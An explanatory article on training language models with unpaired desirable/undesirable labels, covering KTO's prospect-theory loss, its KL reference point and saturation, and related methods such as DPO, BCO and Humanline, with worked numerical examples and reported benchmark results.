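# Training language models on unpaired good-or-bad labels: KTO and related methods

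## Training on single labelled answers instead of comparisons

Developers usually train a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce good answers to instructions. A later stage, preference training, uses people's judgements of answers to make the model more likely to give the kind they like. The standard methods for this stage need comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. A smaller family of methods needs only single answers, each marked good or bad. The best known of these is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It is based on a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses.

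### Two kinds of record

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a page in the documentation of TRL (an open-source library for training language models), shows the same toy example in both forms. A record of paired data holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one:

`{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}`

A record of unpaired data holds a prompt, one answer and a true-or-false label:

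`{"prompt": "The sky is", "completion": " blue.", "label": True}`

An unpaired dataset can contain this second record without containing "green" anywhere. It may have no prompt with both a good answer and a bad one. Papers in this area call the two labels desirable and undesirable.

Pairs are easy to convert into single labels. Each chosen answer becomes a desirable example and each rejected answer becomes an undesirable one, so n pairs become 2n examples. The software described in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* does this automatically when a user supplies paired data. The reverse conversion doesn't work for a prompt with only one answer, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

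Splitting a pair into one good and one bad example can mislabel the loser, which may be a perfectly good answer that was compared with a better one. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who split pairs this way themselves, call it "a naive assumption". This mislabelling may affect much of the evidence on KTO, because the standard academic datasets come as pairs and researchers often split them to test the method.

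### Where single labels come from

The most obvious source of single labels is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer, which let a user rate that answer alone. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask their users for this feedback. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that comparisons generally come from paid raters, while users could supply thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels at a much larger scale. They add that comparing gets harder as models improve, because a rater then has to choose between two strong answers. KTO's designers expected a single label to be a weaker signal than a comparison and hoped that the larger number of labels would make up for it.

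Programs can supply labels too. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, a paper from 2026 on training models to write code, uses KTO with an outcome label that comes from running tests on the generated program: 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train on the share of test cases that a program passes, a score that belongs to one answer by its nature. They note that it loses information when someone turns it into a preference. A program that passes nine tests out of ten beats one that passes eight, and it also beats one that passes none, and the two paired records look alike. (A strict pass-or-fail label throws away a different part of the score, since nine out of ten then counts as a failure.)

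Ratings on a scale become labels once someone picks a threshold. Jung and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators scored answers for helpfulness on a five-step scale. They counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and 3 or lower as a thumbs-down. The threshold reflects a judgement about what counts as good enough, and a different one would change some of the labels.

### The policy, the reference model and the best trade-off

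All of these methods treat the language model as a policy, π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x. Beside it stands the reference model, π_ref(y|x), a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of this stage, normally just after SFT. The quantity that runs through everything below is the implied reward, the log of the ratio between the two:

r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

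r is zero for every answer at the start of training. If an answer becomes twice as probable, its r is log 2, or about 0.69. If an answer becomes less probable, its r is negative.

Preference training usually aims at a compromise. Let R(x, y) be the true reward, a number for how good the answer really is. The policy should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model, so it should maximize

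average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; here it equals the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. The factor β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having the pull at all. In practice the reward comes from a learned model that is accurate only near the text it has seen, and without the pull a policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

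This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing these products by their sum, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the factors close to 1 and the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets the rewards largely determine the policy.

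One could try to reach this optimum by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training, receives a score for each and shifts towards the high-scoring ones. This works with single scores, but constantly sampling from a large model is slow and takes a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning cannot directly reuse an existing log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The methods in this family instead learn from a fixed set of labelled answers.

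### Why pairs make the problem easy

Taking logs of the solution and rearranging gives the relation on which the whole subject turns. For the best policy,

r(x, y) = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The implied reward is the true reward divided by β, minus log Z(x). This last term, the prompt offset, depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Computing it directly requires summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible for text.

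Rafailov and colleagues found a way never to compute it. They started from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, which holds that the probability of a person preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both carry the same offset, and subtraction removes it. What remains is β times the difference of the two implied rewards, which anyone can compute from the policy and the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that follows from this, minimizes the average over all pairs of

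−log σ( β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. There is no separate reward model to train and no sampling during training.

This loss controls only the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, so it stays the same if both rewards fall by the same amount. Matrenok and colleagues point out that training on pairs often lowers the probability of both answers, and that the lost probability then moves to answers outside the data.

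### What a single label leaves open

As Richemond and colleagues explain, the offset cancels in pairwise methods but stays in the equation when there is only one answer, because there is no second answer to subtract. A single-answer method therefore has to learn the offset or make an assumption about it.

Two example prompts show the effect. In both, β = 1, a good answer has reward 1, and a bad answer has reward 0. The reference model gives good answers a total probability of one half on prompt A, an ordinary factual question, and one twentieth on prompt B, a hard programming task. Z is then e times the probability of a good answer, plus the probability of a bad one, and the other quantities follow from the formulas above.

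| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of good answers | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Z | 1.859 | 1.086 |
| Prompt offset, log Z | 0.620 | 0.082 |
| Best implied reward, good answer | 0.380 | 0.918 |
| Best implied reward, bad answer | −0.620 | −0.082 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of good answers under the best policy | 0.731 | 0.125 |

A comparison uses only the difference between good and bad, which is 1 on both prompts, but the levels differ between the prompts. A good answer to prompt A should gain a little probability and a good answer to prompt B should gain a lot, even though both have the same label, "good". A bad answer to prompt A should lose almost half of its probability. A bad answer to prompt B should barely change, because nearly everything the reference model writes there is bad, so there are few good answers to shift probability to.

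A method that ignored this and used the average of the two offsets, 0.351, for both prompts would aim for an implied reward of 0.649 on every good answer and −0.351 on every bad one. On prompt A, the probabilities needed to meet those targets add up to 1.31, which is impossible for any policy. On prompt B, they add up to only 0.76, and the policy must still assign the remaining 0.24 to some answer.

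The gap between prompts widens as β shrinks, and Matrenok and colleagues put the useful range at 0.1 or below. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives almost all its probability to good answers on both prompts. The probability of good answers can then only double for prompt A, but it grows nearly twentyfold for prompt B. Their implied rewards are 0.69 for prompt A and 2.99 for prompt B, and the offsets are 9.31 and 7.01 respectively.

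Zero works as a dividing line when the true reward takes only two values, as in this example, because good answers then always end above it and bad ones below. It fails when the label is a threshold on a finer-grained reward. For example, a reference model might give two answers to a prompt equally often, with rewards of 1 and 2, both good enough for a thumbs-up. At β = 1, the best implied rewards are −0.620 and 0.380. The weaker answer should lose probability even though the user liked it, because the model could have given a better one.

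This matters only because Z is hard to estimate. Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers, so in principle one could sample answers, score them and take the mean. But rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take roughly 10^40 samples. Z is much easier to estimate when rewards are 0 or 1, because it then depends only on the share of good answers. But an unpaired dataset may have only one answer per prompt, often from a model other than the reference model, and that gives very little information about the share.

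The best policy does not depend on the level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a fixed number to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, because Z absorbs the addition. A method for single labels needs the level only to determine how far each answer should move. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples does not need it because, as Richemond and colleagues explain, any number subtracted from the rewards for a given prompt averages out of the update when the answers come from the current policy. With answers from a fixed file, it generally does not average out, and a wrong level pushes the policy in a wrong direction.

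The methods differ mainly in how they set the missing level. KTO measures each implied reward against a reference point, z0, which is an estimate of the KL divergence, and uses the same z0 for every example in a small batch. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, subtracts a constant δ halfway between the average scaled implied rewards of the good and the bad answers. Richemond and colleagues instead train a function alongside the policy to learn a separate baseline for each prompt.

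## Prospect theory and human-aware losses

KTO's reference point comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. In the dominant theory until then, people value a gamble by averaging the utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. In prospect theory, people instead judge each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and weight it by a distorted version of its probability. KTO uses only the gains and losses, and a later method, Humanline, adds the distorted probabilities.

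### How people value gains and losses

For *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. They used these choices to find the sure sum each student considered as good as each gamble. An even chance of winning $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average, but the median student valued it at $36. The median student considered an even chance of losing $100 or nothing as bad as a sure loss of $42, and so would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $50.

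A value function with two branches summarizes the pattern:

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0

v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α if z < z0

Here z is the outcome and z0 is the reference point, often what the person has now. The median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, which means each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

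With the reference point at zero, a gain of $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5. A loss of $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice the value of a $100 gain.

Tversky and Kahneman trusted the general shape more than these estimates, because fitting a formula tests the theory and the choice of formula together. A more direct question gave a ratio nearer 2. The median student would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $202. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a similar mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102.

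### What counts as a human-aware loss

To apply this to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the dollars with implied reward. They call a loss human-aware (a HALO) if someone can write it as

average over the data of a(x, y) · v( l(y) · r(x, y) − z0 ) + C

where z0 is the average of l(y′) · r(x, y′) over answers y′ drawn from a distribution Q. The parts must meet these conditions:

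- l(y) is a positive scaling factor.
- Q is a distribution over answers to the prompt, and it fixes the reference point.
- v never decreases, and it is concave for gains, meaning that its slope never rises as the gain grows.
- a(x, y) is either −1 or +1. It is −1 where a higher implied reward should lower the loss.
- C depends on the data alone.

This list omits loss aversion, although Ethayarajh and colleagues name it among the main features of a value function. Their definition also allows any rising curve for losses. They explain that a minority of people avoid risk with losses as well as with gains, so these people's value functions are concave everywhere.

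DPO fits the definition if the rejected answer y_l is treated as part of the prompt. Let Q put all its probability on y_l, and set l = β, v(z) = log σ(z), a = −1 and C = 0. The reference point is then β · r(x, y_l), and applying the formula to the chosen answer gives the DPO loss.

Relative to its value at zero, the log-sigmoid assigns 0.38 to a gain of 1 and −0.62 to a loss of 1. For a gain and a loss of 2, the values are 0.57 and −1.43. DPO therefore has a kind of loss aversion, even though Rafailov and colleagues derived it from a statistical model of comparisons without drawing on prospect theory. The log-sigmoid only partly resembles the human curve. It approaches a straight line for large losses, so sensitivity doesn't diminish there. Losses also outweigh equal gains by a ratio that grows with their size, from 1.6 to 2.5 in these examples, while in Tversky and Kahneman's formula the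 ratio stays at λ.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, takes more work to fit to the definition of a human-aware loss. It operates on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model generates one at a time. Each token has an advantage A, which measures how much better it was than expected, and a ratio q, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under an earlier one. Training raises q where A is positive and lowers it where A is negative. PPO-Clip removes the incentive to push q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat log q as the implied reward and choose Q as a mixture of the two policies for which the average of log q is zero. The value function is then e^z, with a ceiling of 1 + ε for positive advantages and a floor of 1 − ε for negative ones.

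The proof for PPO-Clip is looser than the one for DPO. It uses −A in place of the sign a, and its value function v changes with the sign of the advantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues check only that v never decreases. But e^z curves upwards, so v isn't concave for gains when the advantage is negative. PPO-Clip therefore does not strictly meet their definition of a human-aware loss.

Two other methods do not use human-aware losses. Conditional SFT trains on both good and bad answers, each preceded by a marker for its label. After training, every prompt includes the "good" marker. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It penalizes the model unless the chosen answer's log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and it adds an ordinary SFT loss.

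Both losses depend only on the policy's own probabilities. Writing log π(y|x) as an implied reward minus a reference point would require the reference point to equal −log π_ref(y|x) for every answer y. But each prompt has only one reference point, and a reference model assigns different probabilities to different answers. The mismatch also appears when the policy and the reference model are identical. Every implied reward is then zero, so a human-aware loss has the same value whichever model is used, but the conditional SFT loss still varies because some models predict the training answers better than others.

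### The experiment behind the idea

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether it matters that a loss is human-aware by training seven models with four methods: conditional SFT, SLiC, DPO and an offline version of PPO. The models were Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then judged the helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness of each trained model's answers against the answers that SFT would have used as targets, many of which were written by people.

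The offline PPO used no reward model and generated no new answers. It gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and the reference model stayed frozen.

DPO and offline PPO matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only for the two of the seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Those two were also the only models to reach a win rate of 50 percent, and only with the human-aware losses. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT.

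Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. This was surprising because developers usually work hard to learn an accurate reward, and here two fixed rewards did nearly as well. The result suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough with a suitable loss, and it led to KTO. The experiment did not test unpaired data, since the +1 and −1 labels came from splitting pairs. Offline PPO was also sensitive to its settings, and stable training needed a separate KL penalty and a much wider clipping range than usual (0.25 to 4.0 instead of 0.8 to 1.2).

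### Does human bias explain the success?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases. They also acknowledge that a comparison of four methods is weak evidence about two very large families of losses. The comparison is also confounded, because both winning methods measure the policy against a reference model inside the loss and neither losing method does. The gap could come entirely from the reference model rather than from the shape of the value function.

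A more direct test is to change only the value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with KTO, whose value function is a logistic curve that flattens for both large gains and large losses. They trained one chat model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on the preference dataset UltraFeedback and scored it on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

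| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| KTO with its logistic curve, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with DPO's log-sigmoid curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad answers weighted twice as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers weighted twice as heavily | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The logistic curve did best, which gives some support to diminishing sensitivity on both sides. But being a human-aware loss guarantees very little about performance. KTO with a straight line is also a human-aware loss, because the line never decreases and its slope never rises, yet the BBH score collapsed.

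Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to how people weigh losses against gains, lowered the BBH score by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a task such as preventing toxic text might call for the opposite weighting. That seems plausible, but the weight would then depend on the task rather than on how people perceive losses.

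The logistic curve also has a derivation without any psychology. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, build on earlier work by Haldar that treats preference losses as estimates of the distance between two distributions, one of good answers and one of bad answers. For a broad family of distance measures, the f-divergences, the loss has the form

−(average of g(β · r) over good answers) + (average of h(g(β · r)) over bad answers)

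where g is an increasing function and h follows from the choice of measure. At its minimum the loss equals minus the distance. Take total variation as the measure, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and a logistic curve for g. In that case h changes nothing, and the loss is half the average of σ(β · r) over bad answers minus half its average over good answers. Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss with equal weights, equal numbers of good and bad answers, and the reference point at zero. A psychological theory and a statistical one thus lead to nearly the same formula, so the formula's success cannot tell them apart.

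Tversky and Kahneman fitted the value function to choices about money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently. The students in the 1992 experiment could see the dollar amounts on the screen, but someone rating a chatbot's answer can't see the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it, so the rater doesn't experience the implied reward as an amount.

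*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the mathematical form to continuous control, where a policy chooses physical actions instead of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which take the limits of hardware into account. They say they do not mean to suggest that a simple loss fully captures human behaviour.

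### Humanline and distorted probabilities

The students in the 1992 experiment also misjudged chances in a regular way. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payoff, and a 95 percent chance at only $78. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a weighting function,

w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1 − p)^γ )^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At γ = 0.61, a 5 percent chance counts as about 13 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 79 percent.

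KTO omits the weighting function because people never see a language model's full distribution over answers. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores it to explain why online training, in which the policy learns from new answers it generates during training, generally beats offline training on a fixed dataset.

Their argument begins with ω, the probabilities that a person implicitly assigns to a model's possible outputs. Human utility is the value of each outcome weighted by ω. If the training answers come from some other distribution Q, the error in the estimated utility is at most

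max|v| · √( 2 · KL(ω ‖ Q) )

so the training data should resemble ω. Liu and colleagues assume that ω is a distorted version of the current policy's own probabilities. Fresh answers from the policy then come fairly close to it, while answers from a weaker or stronger model can lie much further away.

Nobody can sample from ω directly, so Liu and colleagues filter tokens instead. For each token, they draw a random lower and upper limit and check whether the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's falls between them. Tokens whose ratio falls outside the limits stay in the text but don't affect the update. The limits depend on random numbers drawn from Beta distributions, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. If these distributions shrink to single points, the limits become fixed. With limits of 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the result is the clipping used in PPO and in Group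 Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular simplification of PPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that clipping, which PPO's designers introduced to keep training stable, also reproduces a human distortion of probability.

The link to human perception is weakest at this last step. The weighting function leads to one specific distribution, Beta(γ, 1), where γ is the human parameter. But the derivation of clipping lets both parameters of the Beta distribution vary freely and grow without bound, so γ drops out. The fixed limits can then take almost any values, including ones unrelated to how people see probabilities. The derivation also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers, which is often untrue of offline data.

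The resulting training rule applies to DPO, KTO and GRPO. Every k steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, the training program copies the policy's weights into the reference model. With k = 1, the reference model is one step behind the policy, so the implied reward measures the policy's latest change rather than its total change since the start of training. The program also limits each token's log ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before it enters the loss, which keeps the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48.

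Liu and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 3 8B Instruct with prompts from UltraFeedback. The scores below are win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. They include a correction for length, because such judges tend to favour long answers.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
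|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |

With the new rule, offline training matched online training for all three losses, and for GRPO it took less than a sixth of the time. The KTO result is less solid because most of the improvement comes from the length correction. Offline KTO's answers became shorter, and its uncorrected score rose only from 14.1 to 14.7, compared with 19.5 for online KTO. When the offline answers came from a different model, Gemma 2 9B, the uncorrected score rose from 15.3 to 20.3. All of these KTO runs used split pairs. In the online runs, splitting the best and worst of eight scored answers worked better than labelling answers good or bad by a threshold.

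The source of the offline answers mattered even more for a larger model, Gemma 2 27B. With the humanline version of DPO, it scored 67.5 when trained on answers from Gemma 2 9B, about the same as the 66.5 from online training, but only 56.3 when trained on answers from Llama 3 8B. As a rough check of whether offline data are good enough, Liu and colleagues suggest seeing whether the starting model already assigns the answers a fairly high probability. Training on the least probable quarter of the data gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

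Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and clipping closed the remaining gap. Without the update, performance fell to the offline level. This matters for the psychological account because updating the reference model does not follow from the weighting function. Liu and colleagues justify it separately, arguing that the standard for judging a policy should change with the policy.

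Liu and colleagues also tried the humanline version of GRPO on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and rewards for format and correctness. Ordinary GRPO got significantly worse when it collected new answers every 64 steps instead of at every step. The humanline version did not, and it matched the online model's accuracy of 59.3 percent, as long as the reference model was updated only every 12 to 24 steps. Updating it at every step made training collapse. They note that human utility seems irrelevant to whether a solution is correct, but suggest it might still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that both humanline changes limit how far out-of-date answers can shift the policy, which would help whether or not a person is judging.

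## How the KTO loss works

KTO's loss is Tversky and Kahneman's value function with three changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a sigmoid, tied the weights to the labels instead of to gains and losses, and used the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model as the reference point.

### From the value function to the loss

The power curve's slope for gains is 0.88 · (z − z0)^(−0.12), which grows without limit as z approaches z0. Training starts at this point, because every answer has r = 0 at the first step and z0 is also 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the exponent makes optimization numerically unstable. The sigmoid σ, which also appears in the DPO loss, has a similar S-shape that is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. Unlike the power curve, it stays between 0 and 1.

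The factor β inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret a large β as strong risk aversion for gains and strong risk seeking for losses. In practice, β works much as it does in DPO.

In prospect theory, λ multiplies every outcome below the reference point. KTO instead multiplies every desirable example by λ_D and every undesirable one by λ_U, both 1 by default. The two schemes coincide if training ends with every desirable answer above z0 and every undesirable one below it. Before then they can differ, because a desirable answer still below z0 counts as a loss but keeps the weight λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving such answers a higher weight, but they didn't test this.

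The loss for a desirable answer is

λ_D · ( 1 − σ( β · (r(x, y) − z0) ) )

and for an undesirable answer it is

λ_U · ( 1 − σ( β · (z0 − r(x, y)) ) )

KTO minimizes the average loss over all examples. With both weights at 1, every example starts with a loss of one half. The loss falls towards 0 as a desirable answer's implied reward rises above z0, or as an undesirable answer's drops below it.

### What the KL divergence does to the prompt offset

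In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that a person judges an answer against everything the policy might have written for that prompt. The average implied reward of the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, so

z0 = KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

This choice has a useful property that follows from the formulas for the best policy. There, r = R/β − log Z for each answer. Averaging over the policy's own answers gives z0 = (average R)/β − log Z, and subtracting one from the other gives

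r(x, y) − z0 = ( R(x, y) − average R ) / β

The prompt offset cancels without a second answer, leaving a measure of how much better this answer is than the policy's typical answer to the same prompt. On prompt A from the earlier example, with β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.111, so a good answer is 0.269 above the reference point and a bad one is 0.731 below it. On prompt B, the KL divergence is 0.043, so a good answer is 0.875 above the reference point and a bad one is 0.125 below it.

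The cancellation needs the exact KL divergence for each prompt, but KTO uses a rough estimate shared by many prompts. The KTO loss also doesn't have its minimum at this best policy. The sigmoid is still fairly steep for good answers there, so further training keeps making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely until they reach the flat part of the curve or training stops.

### Estimating z0 during training

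Computing the KL divergence properly would mean sampling fresh answers from the policy for every prompt, which is slow. KTO uses answers already in the microbatch, the small group of examples that one device processes together. The steps for a microbatch of m examples are:

1. Shift the answers by one place, so that prompt x1 goes with answer y2, x2 with y3, and so on, with xm taking y1.
2. Compute log(π/π_ref) for each of these mismatched pairs.
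3. Average the m results.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with 0.
5. Use this number as z0 for every example in the microbatch, and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

If four mismatched pairs have log ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2, their average is 2, so z0 is 2. If the log ratios are −3, −1, 1 and −1, the average is −1 and z0 is set to 0. Unlike a true KL divergence, this average can be negative because the answers do not come from the policy.

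Pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt requires an extra pass through the models. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this worthwhile because annotators or researchers often chose the matched answers as clear examples of good or bad, so those answers have unusually high or low implied rewards. Mismatched answers give a more neutral estimate of how far the policy has moved.

The KL estimate is still biased. The formula requires answers that the policy would write to the given prompt, but the estimate uses mismatched answers, such as a recipe paired with a calculus question. A single estimate is also used for prompts whose true KL divergences may differ widely. Replacing negative averages with 0 reduces the variance but raises the estimate. If the mismatched log ratios are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the estimate after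 this replacement averages about 2.8 for a microbatch of two, 2.0 for four and 0.5 for sixty-four, although the correct value is 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by arguing that people don't see the policy's full distribution either, and would rely on the answers they had rated recently. That may be true, but it doesn't bring the estimate any closer to the quantity in the formula. Jung and colleagues criticize this choice of reference point, and BCO replaces it with the constant δ.

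Accumulating many microbatches into one large update does not improve the estimate of z0, since each microbatch has its own. Hugging Face warns TRL users about this. TRL also pairs each prompt with a neighbouring answer before training begins, so it has to read the data in a fixed order. If a preference pair has been split into two examples that are next to each other in the file, TRL can pair the prompt with its own other answer.

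If SFT has already used the same desirable answers, and the SFT model is the reference model, the estimate quickly approaches 0. This is because the policy has little left to learn from the good answers and mostly spreads the probability it takes from the bad ones thinly over other text. The estimate may even be too low, because the policy can learn to make a bad answer less likely after any prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that z0 can be set to 0 in this case, which saves the extra pass. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT, or when the SFT data were not part of the KTO data.

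### The gradient and saturation

Write z for r(x, y) − z0. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)), and both π_ref and z0 are constants in the update, so only log π(y|x) contributes a gradient. For a desirable answer, the gradient of the loss is

−λ_D · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇log π(y|x)

For an undesirable answer, the expression is the same but with λ_U and a plus sign. Each update therefore raises the probability of a desirable answer or lowers the probability of an undesirable one. The factor β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) determines the strength of the update.

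This factor peaks at β/4, when r equals z0, and shrinks as r moves away from z0 in either direction. The table gives its value for a desirable answer with β = 0.1, z0 = 2 and λ_D = 1. For comparison, the last column gives the factor that DPO's log-sigmoid curve would produce in the same place.

| Implied reward r | KTO's sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.0015 | 0.0985 |
| −20 | 0.0090 | 0.0900 |
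| −10 | 0.0178 | 0.0769 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.0244 | 0.0426 |
| 20 | 0.0122 | 0.0142 |

For desirable answers that the policy has already learned, the log-sigmoid and KTO losses both have small gradients. They differ on desirable answers to which the policy gives far less probability than the reference model does. At r = −40, the log-sigmoid's gradient is close to its maximum, while KTO's is about one seventeenth of its size at r = 5, so these answers have little effect on KTO training.

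In Proposition 4.1, Ethayarajh and colleagues state the general result that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as r − z0 tends to plus or minus infinity, provided that the size of ∇log π(y|x) stays bounded. This is the current version of the proposition; they revised the proofs and wording of their theorems after publication.

Saturation depends on how far an answer's probability has moved during training, not on how low it is. At the first step r is 0 for every answer, however improbable, so every example gets the full β/4. An answer's r reaches −40 only if training on other examples lowers its probability. Because r is a sum over tokens, a small change per token is enough in a long answer. A 400-token answer reaches −40 if each token becomes about 10 percent less probable on average. The same change per token leaves a 40-token answer at −4, where the KTO update is still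 almost at full strength.

z0 is never below zero, which introduces a slight asymmetry. With z0 = 2, an undesirable answer at r = −10 is 12 below the reference point, while a desirable answer at r = 10 is only 8 above it. The bad answer therefore saturates a little sooner.

### Wrong labels or hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues see saturation as a possible advantage. Human feedback contains many errors, and a "desirable" answer may have a very negative implied reward because somebody labelled it wrongly. If most of the data push the policy away from such answers, KTO stops learning from the mislabelled one and avoids fitting the error.

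Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that KTO may stop learning from correct examples that are hard to learn. For example, a correct solution to a difficult programming task might share most of its text with many failed attempts. Training on the failures could lower the correct solution's implied reward too, and by the time it reaches r = −40, its own label barely raises it. The loss depends only on the label and the implied reward, which are the same for a hard example as for a mislabelled one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting. At r = −40 and z0 = 2, an example has 6 percent of the maximum strength with β = 0.1, and 96 percent with β = 0.01. The lower β keeps the model learning from hard examples, but also from mislabelled ones.

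The sigmoid offers a second kind of protection against wrong labels, and this one doesn't depend on ignoring anything. With both weights at 1, an answer that would have loss ℓ under the correct label has loss 1 − ℓ under the wrong one. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ + ε · (1 − ℓ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · ℓ

For a fixed z0, labeling errors shrink the gradient but don't change its direction, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Unequal error rates act like a change in the weights on good and bad answers. If 10 percent of the good answers and 30 percent of the bad ones are mislabeled, their gradients are multiplied by 0.8 and 0.4, so the good answers count twice as much as intended relative to the bad ones.

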